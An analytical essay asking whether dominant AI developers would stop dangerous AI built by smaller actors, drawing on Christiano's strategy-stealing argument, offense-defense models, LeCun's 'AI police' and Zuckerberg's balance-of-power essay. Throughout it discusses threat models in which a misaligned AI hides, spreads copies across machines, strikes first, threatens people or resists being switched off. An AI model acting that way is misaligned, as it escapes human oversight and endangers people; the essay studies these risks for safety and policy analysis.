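# Would dominant AI developers stop dangerous AI built by smaller actors?

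## The claim that the leaders would stop dangerous AI, and what it assumes

Only a few companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, because training one takes specialised chips, large data centres and scarce staff. A leading developer is a company or state project whose AI systems and computing power clearly exceed those of most others. A smaller actor is any builder or user of AI with far fewer resources, from a start-up to a criminal group or a weak state. Dangerous AI means a system that could cause mass harm, because its user intends harm or because it pursues goals nobody gave it.

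Some people expect the leaders to protect everyone else from what smaller actors might build. The idea is about as old as OpenAI, now one of the leading developers. In a 2015 interview, the journalist Steven Levy asked its co-founders whether giving AI away would help a "Dr. Evil". *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) quotes Sam Altman's reply that "many, many AIs, will work to stop the occasional bad actors". Altman was relying on there being many AIs, and he feared a single dominant AI with nothing to counteract it.

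Other versions rely more on whoever is strongest. AISafety.info's *Why can't we just use a friendly AI to stop bad AIs?* credits AI researcher Yann LeCun and others with suggesting that "good guys" could counter misuse with more powerful defensive AI. *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* instead describes a coalition in which "safe actors" team up until they outnumber the unsafe ones and can slow or stop them.

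The strongest version of the claim is that the leaders would watch for dangerous AI, notice it early and stop it, because they have both the resources and the incentive. They have more computing power, better models and more staff than any smaller actor, and a catastrophe could destroy their markets, their data centres and their freedom to operate. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the American research organisation RAND, makes a good argument about resources. A rogue AI would have to get its computing power by breaking into machines, against their defences, while an AI sent to hunt it could use whole data centres. Vermeer says this argument holds only if an AI's capability depends on the computing power available to it.

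### What "stopping" could mean

The word covers at least four different acts, and success at one of them says little about the others.

A leader can withhold the chips, computing time or model that a smaller actor needs. According to *To defend against malicious AI* (Nouri, 2025), in August 2025 Washington barred exports of Nvidia's top AI chips to China and other countries of concern, and required American cloud companies to flag foreign customers who trained large models. A company cannot impose an export ban, but it can refuse access to its own model. Anthropic, another leading developer, blocks requests for help with chemical weapons such as sarin. Neither barrier is complete. Huawei worked around the chip ban by networking hundreds of chips into one system, and in safety drills Anthropic's Opus 4 model still produced detailed instructions for acquiring dangerous viruses.

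Hardening makes targets more difficult to attack, for example by patching software. The dangerous system still exists but achieves less. Nouri reports that AI systems automatically found and repaired software vulnerabilities in the AI Cyber Challenge run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The attraction of hardening, according to *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, is that a defence that could stop a superintelligent attacker would work whether the attacker was an AI out of control, a criminal's tool, a rogue state or an AI company trying to seize power.

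Disabling means shutting the system down or deleting it. For an AI that has copied itself onto machines around the world, Vermeer considers a "hunter/killer" AI, which would break into the same machines and remove the copies. He calls the idea speculative.

Finally, a leader can outcompete the builder by selling a safer and cheaper model, so a careless start-up may run out of money before it trains its next one. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, a forum post written partly with AI, argues that this may not help much, because theft can also be profitable, lawful firms don't compete for that business, and an AI might need only a small economic footprint to do enormous damage.

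Withholding and disabling are forms of suppression, which means they prevent, disable or destroy another actor's AI. Outcompeting can have the same effect through ordinary commerce. Hardening differs from all three because it protects the target and leaves the other actor's system alone. A bank doesn't need permission to patch its own software, but a company that deletes a program from a stranger's server breaks the law in most countries, even if it has good reasons.

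### Misuse, lost control and downloaded models

A smaller actor might misuse a model to help with an attack, or it might mean no harm but lose control of a system it has built. An AI system is aligned if it tries to do what its developers or users intend, and misaligned if it does not. The Washington Times (2025) reported a similar definition from an expert who warned that a misaligned system might cause harm its operators never wanted. An aligned system is not necessarily good, since one that faithfully serves a poisoner is aligned with the poisoner.

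Discussions of the claim often overlook this difference. *Should AI Be Open*, the essay that quoted Altman's interview, complained that both sides kept talking about who would "use" a superhuman intelligence "as if it were a microwave" (Future of Life Institute copy).

The difference matters to anyone who wants to intervene, because an owner who has lost control may hand over the passwords and ask for help, while an owner who wants the harm will hide the system and resist. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* adds the owner who sincerely does not believe the system is dangerous. This may be the most awkward case for a leading developer, because the owner could be a law-abiding, well-meaning start-up that, as far as the leader can tell, could be right about its system.

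It also matters whether the smaller actor builds a model or downloads one. Training a new model near the frontier takes chips, electricity and specialists, all of which leave traces. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and its developer can then no longer withdraw it or enforce its safeguards. A user needs no permission and far less hardware than the developer did, and Nouri sees no practical way to stop a determined person from turning such a model into a weapon. Withholding inputs therefore helps against downloaders only while open-weight models trail the best closed ones.

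### Seven assumptions

The claim rests on a chain:

1. A leader exists when the danger arises.
2. The leader can trust its own AI.
3. It detects the danger.
4. It can act before the harm.
5. It is willing to act.
6. The law, or whoever has authority over the leader, permits it to act.
7. Someone can hold the leader to stopping only what is dangerous.

If any one of the first six fails, the dangerous system goes unstopped, or the leader stops it only by luck or by breaking the law. If each of the six held nine times out of ten, independently of the others, all six would hold together only about 53 per cent of the time. This figure is an illustration rather than an estimate, because the six are not independent in practice (a leader far ahead of its rivals probably also detects more). The example still shows why having more computing power cannot settle the question alone. Hardening does not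 depend on all six, since a defender can patch a system without knowing who will attack it.

The claim requires a leader whose lead is large enough and lasts. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a school of thought that expects such a lead to come from recursive self-improvement. AI systems would improve AI systems, so each advance would speed up the next, and a developer that reached this stage slightly ahead would pull further away. It would eventually gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals, and could then forcibly stop every other AI programme. This is one of three expert doctrines in the paper. Adherents of another expect AI to transform the economy without ever giving one actor that kind of superiority.

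The same school assumes that the leader stays in control of its own AI (the assumption of trust). AISafety.info says that nobody currently knows how to align a defensive AI reliably. Making an AI safe can also make it weaker. In *The second system problem*, dynomight imagines a guardian AI whose makers keep it safe by making it slower, less intelligent or narrower in what it may do. It loses to the first AI that someone builds without those limits, unless it has an unassailable lead or orders to stop anyone else from building. Vermeer similarly says that a version of the hunter/killer AI that humans can control may be too constrained to win, though he thinks superior computing power might make up the difference.

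Detecting dangerous AI is harder than it looks, because the source of a cyberattack is not obvious. RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise put participants in the place of the US president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack. They learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible only in the second turn, set about a week later. RAND scripted that delay, so it is not evidence of how long attribution would really take. But attribution did emerge as a key need for shaping the international response.

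Whether the leader can then act in time depends heavily on the offence-defence balance, meaning the resources a defender needs to counter a given amount of resources used in attack. If defence takes a hundred times the resources of attack, a leader with fifty times the attacker's resources still loses. The balance differs between fields; infecting people, for example, may be easier than curing them. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* concludes that an attacker who wins in a single field defeats the whole defence if that field is enough for a takeover. A commenter on *Six thoughts on AI safety* makes the related objection that aligned AI systems would need a workable defence, with enough lead time, against every dangerous technology that anyone develops. This objection places a real burden of proof on those who expect defence to succeed, though it doesn't show that any particular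 defence must fail.

A dangerous AI is harder to stop once it has spread. Vermeer examined what the United States could do alone, and at short notice, about a hostile AI that was already spreading worldwide. Electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions might destroy the electronics it runs on, but he roughly estimates that covering a tenth of the Earth's land would take 150 detonations, and other nuclear powers might mistake them for a first strike. Shutting down the internet would cripple ordinary life, and a capable AI could probably get around the shutdown. He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably and that prevention matters most. His analysis covers only the most extreme emergencies, so it does not rule out stopping a system that is still confined to one data centre.

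The leader may be unwilling to intervene. Its willingness is the assumption that people most often accept without question, because nobody wants a catastrophe. The leader would bear the burden of intervening, while everybody would benefit, including its competitors, so it may prefer to wait for a government or another company to act. It may also doubt its own evidence, and intervening against a harmless rival would hurt the leader and be hard to explain.

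The law is a more concrete obstacle. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* compares the legal roles a defensive AI might fill. A private security company can protect its clients' systems but do little outside them. A police force can act only after someone has broken a law, and only in its own territory. An army or a secret service can act abroad, but at the risk of war. The attacking AI has none of these limits, though the defender has some lawful advantages, such as money, public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities. A leader could ignore the law, but the same post suggests that public anger at a powerful AI acting illegally could grow so large that the AI would have to take over to continue.

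Restraint differs from the other six assumptions because, if it fails, the leader may still stop every dangerous system on Earth. But the leader may also stop harmless competitors, political opponents or anyone who might one day check its power, and call them dangerous. The more fully the other assumptions hold, the more important it is that someone can restrain the leader. AISafety.info notes that a set of cooperating defensive AIs could end up with uncontested power and become what theorists call a singleton, a world order with one highest decision-maker. That could permanently prevent misaligned AI from causing ruin, but it would concentrate power to an extreme degree.

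The following cases test different parts of this chain. A model in which one side holds 99 per cent of all resources bears on whether the leader can act before the harm occurs. Meta's 2026 argument for many competing AI systems concerns the need for a single leader and the problem of restraining one. Proposals for a pivotal act, in which the first developer stops all others, depend on that developer having a decisive lead, AI it can trust and permission to act. The nuclear precedent tests whether leaders would be willing and permitted to act. The restricted cyber models of 2026 also test willingness, along with detection and how much time a lead gives. The breaches by the leaders' own agents bear on whether leaders can trust their AI. The last case, a company that could suppress every rival AI, concerns restraint.

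## What a 99 per cent share of resources would and would not protect

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) considered a world in which people control 99 per cent of resources and misaligned AI controls the other 1 per cent. He hoped that people would keep at least 99 per cent of the future, in expectation. No AI company holds close to 99 per cent of the world's resources, so if the argument fails in this case, it also fails for a leading company with a smaller share.

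### Ninety-nine copies of one strategy

Christiano took the argument from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. In a unit-sum game, each player chooses an action, and the rules then divide a single prize among the players. Shares can't be negative and always add up to one, so one player can gain only if another loses. Taylor also makes the game symmetric, so nobody gets more because of who they are.

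With a hundred equal players, one of them the AI, the proof runs as follows.

1. The AI settles on a strategy, which may include random choices.
2. People divide into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI.
3. Every group plays the AI's strategy, making its own random choices independently.
4. Nothing now distinguishes the AI from any of the groups, so all hundred have the same expected share.
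5. The shares add up to one, so each player expects a hundredth of the prize, and the 99 groups together expect 99 per cent.

The groups don't need to share secrets with one another. This helps, because Taylor thinks a small coalition could spy on a large one more easily than the reverse.

However, the guarantee gives a majority at most its proportional share of the prize, and sometimes less. For example, a coalition with 60 per cent of the players, facing one opponent with 40 per cent, can form only one group of the opponent's size, so it can count on only half the prize.

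Taylor also proved that a majority that does coordinate can sometimes take nearly everything. In her example, the prize goes only to players who choose the most popular action. The majority secretly agrees on a randomly chosen action, which outsiders have to guess. This example is closer to suppression than the first proof, but the majority loses its advantage as soon as someone leaks the secret.

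The 99 per cent is also an average over possible outcomes. In a contest where the winner takes everything, each of the hundred players has a 1 per cent chance of winning. People still hold 99 per cent of the influence in expectation, as the proof requires, but they face a 1 per cent risk of losing all of it. That risk may be tolerable once, but it looks much worse if the contest repeats.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

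People and AI systems are not really interchangeable, so Christiano needed a premise to apply the proof to the real world. His strategy-stealing assumption is that for any strategy a misaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people of similar size has an analogous strategy that would capture "a similar amount of flexible influence over the future". Influence is flexible if people can decide later how to use it.

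Wei Dai complained in the comments that the word "assumption" made this sound like something Christiano believed. Christiano replied that he meant a premise adopted for the sake of argument, and agreed that the research goal of making it true deserved a better name. Dai added that if making it true is too hard, people should work on something else, such as coordinating governments or gaining a large enough advantage to prevent misaligned AI from arising.

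Christiano himself lists eleven ways the assumption could fail, one of which concerns alignment. A misaligned AI thinks on its own behalf, and people can match it only if they have AI systems that think equally well on theirs. Without such systems, none of the 99 groups could work out the strategy they would need to play. The limits that keep an aligned AI safe may also make it weaker, as in dynomight's example of the guardian AI.

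Other failures arise because people are more fragile than software. A misaligned AI could threaten to kill people, and they might have no equally frightening threat to make in return. It could also start a pandemic or cause a famine and survive either one.

Human behaviour could also weaken the protection. The owners of the 99 per cent disagree with one another, follow laws and customs, and have no clear idea of what they want in the long run. Taylor's proof works without cooperation between them, but it requires every group to compete for influence as hard as the AI does. People also care about the present, and money they spend on a holiday doesn't buy influence over the next century. A misaligned AI may have no such competing use for its money. Christiano thought this would give the AI a one-time advantage without changing the basic dynamics. Dai found that too glib, because even a one-time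 loss could deprive people of much of what the universe has to offer.

In the same discussion, Christiano mentioned that people might also give their resources to a misaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time, a failure that probably belonged in the post. This seems quite realistic for a leading developer, which hands more of its own work to AI systems as they improve.

Dai's more basic worry was that an obedient AI will go along with people's mistakes. If it defers to what its users want in the short term, it may pass over a long-term plan too subtle for them to understand, while a misaligned AI carries out such a plan of its own. Christiano answered that users would ask for influence they could use later, and for the AI to keep them in control of it, rather than for something as narrow as a car company. But he accepted that users might be unable to tell whether they were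 in control. His answer therefore relies heavily on an AI that people do not yet fully trust, because the AI must judge whether users are in control as they would after more reflection.

### A first strike that nobody sees coming

The main objection, as one commenter on Christiano's post put it, is that an AI with 1 per cent of the world's resources could hide, prepare, and attack once, so hard that nobody could respond. The commenter compared this to a duel in which the slower cowboy plans to copy the faster one's strategy, which is to shoot first. By the time the slower cowboy has seen enough to copy it, he has been fatally shot. The side with the other 99 per cent could in principle destroy the AI first with overwhelming force, but only if it knew that it had an opponent. The commenter guessed that, with current technology, a group with even 0.25 per cent of the world's resources would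 have a high chance of winning.

Another commenter replied that the objection confuses the assumption with the claim that copying an opponent is a good strategy. The assumption is that if the AI has a good strategy, people with equal resources have one that is just as good. A third commenter pointed out that Christiano's list already discusses these problems.

The reply is right about the logic, but it doesn't help people much. Taylor's proof assumes that people see the AI's strategy before they choose their own, and they can't do that if the AI is hidden.

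The equally good strategy is also badly flawed in this case. If the AI plans to wipe out everyone else without warning, the analogous plan for each of the 99 groups is to do the same, including to the other 98 groups. By symmetry, people would still have 99 per cent of the expected influence, because the survivor would probably be one of the human groups, but hardly anyone would call this a successful defence. People want either a strike aimed only at dangerous AI, which requires detection, or hardening that makes a first strike fail no matter who attempts it.

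In *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists*, Wei Dai later described a different problem, which remains even when both sides can see each other. Dai imagines two rivals with access to the same dangerous button. Whoever presses it has a 60 per cent chance of winning, and otherwise both lose. The cautious rival values its own victory at 3, the other's victory at 2 and a loss for both at 0. The reckless rival values its own victory at 3 and everything else at 0.

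The cautious rival moves first and can press, pass or surrender. If it passes, the reckless rival will press, because a 60 per cent chance of winning is better than the 50 per cent it would have if both passed. The cautious rival can therefore expect a payoff of 1.8 from pressing, 1.2 from passing and 2 from surrendering, so it surrenders, even though it has the same button and the first turn. If it valued the other's victory at less than 1.8, it would press the button itself, and the world would face a 40 per cent chance of ruin.

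Dai's game breaks the unit-sum rule because ruin destroys the prize instead of moving it to someone else. In the replies, one participant argued that the real contest would be mostly unit-sum for people who care chiefly about resources in the distant future, provided that they had almost completely solved alignment. Another said that people who invoke strategy-stealing rarely take it for granted and mostly want to know why it might fail in a given situation. By this participant's count, only two of the failures Christiano describes come from breaking the unit-sum rule. These are fair defences of strategy-stealing as a way to organise one's thinking. But a leader facing a reckless smaller actor is in a situation much closer to Dai's game, since everybody loses in a catastrophe.

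### When attack costs less than defence

In the 2022 essay *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubted that a good AI would be enough to protect everyone from bad ones, partly because attacking may take fewer resources than defending. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

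Scholars of war usually express the offense-defense balance as a ratio. *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, by Glaser and Kaufmann, defines it as the ratio of the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory to the cost of the defender's deployed forces. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, by Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), shows that this ratio can change as both sides spend more, even if their relative spending stays the same.

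For example, a wall that covers half of a border is worth much less than half as much as a complete one, because an attacker can walk around it. Germany exploited such a gap when it invaded France in the Second World War. France had not extended the Maginot Line along the Belgian border, apparently in part because of the cost. When both sides add troops, the attacker benefits at first, because it can mass them at a weak point. Once the defender has enough troops to hold the whole front, further additions on both sides help the defender.

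Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of software flaws. A zero-day is a flaw that an attacker has discovered and the defender has not. If a system contains N flaws, and the defender finds D of them and the attacker finds A, both at random, the attacker can expect to hold A × (N − D) / N zero-days. The table applies their formula to a system with 1,000 flaws. The numbers are illustrative, and the defender contributes 99 per cent of the total effort in every row.

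| Flaws the defender finds | Flaws the attacker finds | Expected zero-days |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 198 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 495 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 990 | 10 | 0.1 |

If everyone's effort increases fivefold, perhaps because of better AI tools, the attacker's supply of zero-days nearly triples, but a tenfold increase almost eliminates it. So a defender with 99 per cent of the resources can be exposed or nearly safe, depending on how much of the system those resources can cover.

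This pattern holds only if full coverage of a weak point stops an attack there and the defender can cover every weak point. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defence could cover every weak point, because interceptors would get in one another's way. In their missile model, doubling both sides' missiles doubles the number of hits. They think drone swarms might behave more like software, but they are far from certain.

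Biology is the more worrying case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage there and that AI may increase it. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* also rates biology as strongly favouring offence, though its ratings are speculative.

Recent evidence on software is more encouraging. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, studied large American firms that received early access to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. Compared with Chinese technology firms without access, they more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed. They fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4 per cent.

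However, the number of exploited flaws did not change, so the lower share does not mean the firms suffered fewer attacks. The study also doesn't show which row of the table describes the world. Garfinkel and Dafoe ask what happens when both sides improve, but Anthropic gave the model to defenders and withheld it from others, so Mosk mainly measured the value of a head start.

Contests between AI agents give a rough idea of what might happen without a resource advantage. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) tested agents in exercises where each side had to break into the other's systems while keeping its own running. It found no statistically significant difference between attackers' success at gaining initial access and defenders' success when a defence counted only if it also kept services available. Attackers therefore do not inevitably have an advantage. But a contest with equal constraints is weak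 evidence about an attacker who can choose the weakest of a million targets.

Garfinkel and Dafoe also found that the defender does better when both sides tend to discover the same flaws, which could happen if they rely on similar AI tools. A leader's earlier access would then be more valuable, because its model would probably find the flaws that a weaker copy would find later.

### Resources that stay unused

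All of this assumes that the owners of the 99 per cent use it for defence. Even if defenders have more computing power, as Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has argued, a hospital gets no protection from computing power it hasn't bought. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues more generally that even a small investment in attack beats no investment in defence, whichever side would have the advantage if both invested.

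Byrnes's other arguments also give reasons why resources might go unused. People may not trust a good AI, or may not give it enough power to protect them. Their reluctance is understandable, because a misaligned AI would ask for the same powers and might give the same reasons. Responsible actors also hold back from measures that are illegal or might hurt bystanders. Byrnes concluded that the remaining remedies are drastic and come close to a pivotal act by the first developer of very capable AI.

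The firms in Mosk's study are a partial counterexample to Byrnes's pessimism about trust, since they let a very capable AI search their own code. But they didn't need anyone else's permission. Byrnes's pessimism is much more convincing about suppression than about hardening, because suppression would require the defensive AI to act on other people's machines.

According to *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, such an intervention would be lawful if the owner consented. Without consent, perhaps only an official police AI could step in, and the police might never have a reason to act if the takeover relied on lawful persuasion.

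### A hundred small actors

Christiano's model has one misaligned AI, but the claim about leading developers has to hold for many smaller actors over many years, which changes the calculation considerably.

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 small actors each have a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. If these risks are independent, the chance that none of them causes one is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63 per cent. The total risk is this high even though the risk from any one actor looks acceptable to many people.

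Now suppose that a leader stops some of the attempts first, choosing at random.

| Share of attempts stopped | Risk with 100 actors | Risk with 1,000 actors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | More than 99.9% |
| 90% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 99% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1% |

A leader that stops nine attempts in ten still leaves the world with almost a one in ten chance of catastrophe. To bring the risk down to about 1 per cent, it has to stop 99 in 100. If the number of actors grows tenfold, because training gets cheaper or a capable open-weight model appears, the share of attempts that the leader misses has to fall to a tenth of what it was to keep the risk the same.

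A leader may also detect an attempt but act too late to stop it, or be forbidden to act. If it detects 99 per cent of attempts but stops only 95 per cent of those, it stops about 94 per cent overall, and the risk with 100 actors is nearly 6 per cent. Unless it stops every attempt it detects, it therefore needs a higher detection rate than those in the table.

Monitoring with a high detection rate can also flag harmless projects. Suppose 10,000 harmless projects resemble the 100 dangerous ones, and the leader's monitoring wrongly flags only 1 per cent of the harmless ones. That would be 100 projects, about as many as the dangerous ones it caught. If the leader stopped every flagged project, about half of those it stopped would be harmless.

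A 1 per cent chance of success would probably deter many criminals, but a misaligned AI that expects its developer to replace it within months may have nothing to lose by trying. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* gives this as a reason to expect early attempts with poor odds. Low odds of success also wouldn't deter a careless company, because it isn't trying to cause harm. It may release a system that has a 1 per cent chance of going terribly wrong.

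The assumption of independence is more doubtful, and relaxing it can raise or lower the estimated risk. If all 100 actors download the same model and it either has a fatal flaw or doesn't, they succeed or fail together, and the total risk is 1 per cent instead of 63. The leader's failures can be correlated too. Suppose its monitoring has a 99 per cent chance of catching every attempt and a 1 per cent chance of missing all of them because of a single blind spot. The overall risk is then about 0.6 per cent, slightly lower than if it missed attempts at random. But the leader could have a perfect record for years without learning whether it has the blind spot, and if it does, the risk is 63 per cent.

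The worst correlation is between skill at causing harm and skill at hiding. Suppose 99 of 100 actors each have a 0.5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and the last has a 50 per cent chance, so the average is about 1 per cent. If the leader stops the first 99 but misses the last, it has stopped 99 per cent of attempts, yet the risk of catastrophe is 50 per cent. It could truthfully report the same success rate if the remaining risk were much lower. To tell the difference, its customers and regulators would need to know which attempts it missed, and the leader often would not know this itself.

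Hardening targets lowers each actor's chance of success. If it cuts that chance from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the risk that at least one of 100 actors succeeds falls to 9.5 per cent, the same as if a leader stopped nine attempts in ten. Hardening also works against actors who are good at hiding, unless they are skilled enough to get past it.

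## Meta's 2026 case for many AI systems that check one another

Yann LeCun expects there to be many capable AI systems, most of them in good hands, and thinks the good ones will deal with the bad. He doesn't expect one company to catch every dangerous system. In January 2024, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he told TIME that if an AI behaves badly, "you'll have smarter, good AIs taking them down". He compared the good AIs to police or armies.

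### LeCun's AI police

LeCun had posted a half-joking version of this argument on Facebook in early 2016, which Muehlhauser (2016) reproduced in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*. He wrote that if somebody built a malevolent AGI, people would only need to build a narrow AI whose sole purpose was to destroy it. He argued that with equal computing power the narrow AI would win, because it could devote all its resources to that goal, while the AGI would also have to use some of its own to take over the world.

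By 2019 LeCun was making the claim in earnest, in a Facebook debate with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Russell argued that a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop anyone switching it off, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records several replies from LeCun. One was that a second machine, designed solely to neutralise an evil superintelligent one, "will win every time" if it has similar computing resources, because specialised machines always beat general ones.

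"Always" is far too strong. A chess program can beat a more general AI at chess, but both have full information about the board, whereas a system built to stop another AI has to find it first.

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, tried to summarise both sides of the same debate. He took Russell to be worried that defensive robots might leave people worse off, since they would carry weapons and could themselves be misaligned. LeCun answered that they would be like police rather than soldiers, with a "jurisdiction" that covered only AI systems and not humans. But LeCun had proposed these police for cases where other safeguards on an AI's behaviour had failed, and somebody would still have to build a police AI that reliably stayed within its jurisdiction. Bengio suspected that the two sides also disagreed about acceptable risk, and that a 99.9 per cent chance of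 solving the problem might satisfy LeCun but did not satisfy Russell.

Readers who discussed the exchange disagreed about how much policing LeCun had in mind. One asked whether he meant stabilising the whole world, and took him to mean only a specialised AI that checks a single other AI. Another thought he meant something like today's international policing, which criminals can evade with moderate difficulty. The difference matters a great deal for the claim about leading developers, because an AI that checks one known system needs little beyond access to that system, while a worldwide AI police force would need to watch everybody's computers and act on them. That would give it much of the concentrated power that LeCun wants to avoid.

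TIME's interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on the use of force, which nobody would have in a world of open-source AI. LeCun replied that many Americans own very powerful weapons even though the police have a legal monopoly on force. But American police can usually muster far more force than a gun owner, and LeCun's AI police would need a similar advantage.

He expected openness to provide it. He argued that if everyone shares their work, progress is as fast as possible and the "bad guys" always trail behind. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from March 2024, he again promised "my smart AI police against your rogue AI", and said that bad people would not have better technology than good people. He also said there that any breakthrough spreads very quickly. Other researchers had reproduced AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, within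 three months. Both statements can be true, but together they suggest that the good side's lead would last only months.

LeCun no longer speaks for Meta. Brown University (2026) introduced him as executive chairman of AMI Labs, an AI start-up. Mark Zuckerberg now makes Meta's argument, which relies less than LeCun's did on an AI that hunts other AIs.

### Zuckerberg's balance of power

Zuckerberg (2026) proposed a "balance of power as the foundation of safety" in *The AI Future Is for Everyone*, a Wall Street Journal article of 28 July. He developed the idea on 10 August in *The Future is for Everyone*, a Meta essay about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every useful task.

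Zuckerberg argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when they were in the wrong. If everyone had one, he thinks, courts would be fairer than they are today. He applies the same reasoning to businesses, governments and AI itself. He also argues that because people's values conflict, a single superintelligence would have to favour some people over others, however good its makers' intentions. He therefore rejects the idea of one benevolent protector. The strongest version of the claim that dominant developers would stop dangerous AI comes close to requiring such a protector.

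He accepts that defenders must be stronger than attackers. Police and armed forces already have more weapons and better intelligence-gathering than criminals. He argues that they will also have more computing power for AI, so they can get "significantly more intelligence from the same models", and that they will sometimes have better models too. An attacker who downloads an open-weight model would face defenders who run many more copies of it, or let it work on a problem for much longer.

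In Meta's essay, the state is the main defender and leading developers have a supporting role. They would lend engineers to help the government harden critical infrastructure, report suspected misuse to the police, and hand over intermediate checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved partway through its training. Very little of this is suppression, because Zuckerberg wants developers to make attacks fail and leaves pursuing the attackers to the authorities.

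His argument about cybersecurity resembles the one about lawyers. If only one person had superintelligent hacking capability, they could break into almost anything, but if everybody had it, people would use it to find and repair the flaws in their own systems. He points out that widely used open-source software has proven more secure because more people can inspect it, and that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used open models to patch its systems after an attack by OpenAI's agents. He expects superintelligence to eventually make most of the world's code verifiably secure.

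Zuckerberg's plan for the near term is less egalitarian. The government would get new models before the public, so that it could fix critical systems first, and he allows for "potentially some period of advantage" in using them. Anthropic gave selected firms the same kind of head start with Mythos Preview, but Zuckerberg wants the head start to be short and to go to the government.

His last line of defence is competition. As many people and businesses as possible would have agents that pursue their own goals and check one another, as buyers and sellers do in a market. Having several leading laboratories whose models have different values would provide a further check. He therefore argues that the most dangerous thing a laboratory can do is train powerful models and keep them for itself, whatever it says about responsibility and safety, because no other system could then check them.

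This is a serious argument about how to restrain a leading AI developer. If a company uses its best model only in-house, outsiders may not know what the model can do, let alone be able to counter it. A rival with a comparable model has a chance of countering it.

But competing agents can check one another only if someone notices what they are doing. Zuckerberg wants laboratories to help the police identify people who misuse AI, but he also promises a fully private mode in which not even Meta can see what a user tells an agent. There are good reasons to want such privacy, but a criminal could use it too, and Meta couldn't report a plot it couldn't see. If the criminal used a downloaded model, Meta would see nothing either. Defenders would then have to wait for signs of the attack itself, which may come early enough to stop a fraud but probably too late to stop a pandemic.

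### One per cent of the world's computing power

Zuckerberg himself raises the hardest problem for a balance of power. Once AI systems can improve themselves, he writes in Meta's essay, any laboratory that doesn't let its AI direct substantial computing power towards recursive self-improvement will fall behind. An AI that did this could theoretically find ways to get 100 or more times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt of electricity. It might then outweigh everyone else combined with only a fraction of the world's computing power, and become the single superintelligence that he fears.

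He doesn't say how small the fraction could be, but it is simple to calculate. Suppose the self-improving system has a share *s* of the world's computing power and gets *k* times as much intelligence from each unit as everyone else does. It has more total intelligence than everyone else combined when *k* × *s* is greater than 1 − *s*, or when *s* is greater than 1/(*k* + 1). For a hundredfold advantage, the threshold is 1/101, or just under 1 per cent.

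| Intelligence per unit of computing power, compared with everyone else | Share of computing power needed to outweigh everyone else |
|---|---|
| The same | 50% |
| 2 times | 33% |
| 10 times | 9.1% |
| 100 times | 0.99% |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% |

Christiano's model gave people 99 per cent of all resources, and a hundredfold gain would cancel almost exactly that advantage.

This matters for the claim about leading developers in two ways. A smaller actor that made the breakthrough first could overtake all the leaders combined if it rented or stole 1 per cent of the world's computing power. A leader that made it first would probably already have more than 1 per cent. It could then suppress every other AI project if it wanted to, and no balance of power would remain to restrain it.

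The calculation is crude. The hundredfold gain is Zuckerberg's hypothetical, not a forecast, and intelligence doesn't simply add up, since a thousand mediocre mathematicians may never prove what one brilliant one can. The calculation also equates intelligence with power, but LeCun pointed out in the 2019 debate that even the most intelligent machine depends on physical equipment that people can attack. A system confined to one data centre might outweigh the world by this measure and still lose its electricity supply. But someone would have to recognise the danger and choose to cut the power, and the laboratory that owned the data centre might do neither.

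Zuckerberg's first answer is that several laboratories could achieve recursive self-improvement at around the same time. If a rival had 1 per cent of the world's computing power and the same hundredfold advantage, the first system would need about 2 per cent to outweigh everyone else, so each additional rival helps. But the rivals would have to be close behind. Zuckerberg calls even a two-month lead "incredibly valuable" in today's market, and it could be worth far more if AI were rapidly improving itself. He also puts little trust in this answer. He writes that the systems could check one another if at least some of them were benevolent, but he sees no clear reason to expect that they would be.

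He puts more weight on the other answer, that people must direct the "significant majority" of intelligence. Meta, other leading laboratories and cloud companies that share this aim would together build enough computing power to stay competitive in self-improvement while using most of it for people's own goals.

Whether this works depends on who benefits from each improvement. Suppose these companies give 20 per cent of their computing power to self-improving AI and 80 per cent to people's personal agents. If every gain in efficiency reaches the agents immediately, people direct 80 per cent of the intelligence. If the self-improving systems alone become 100 times more efficient, they have 2,000 units of intelligence to the agents' 80, or 96 per cent of the total, even though people still control most of the computing power. The essay doesn't say how quickly the gains must be passed on, which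 is probably its most important omission.

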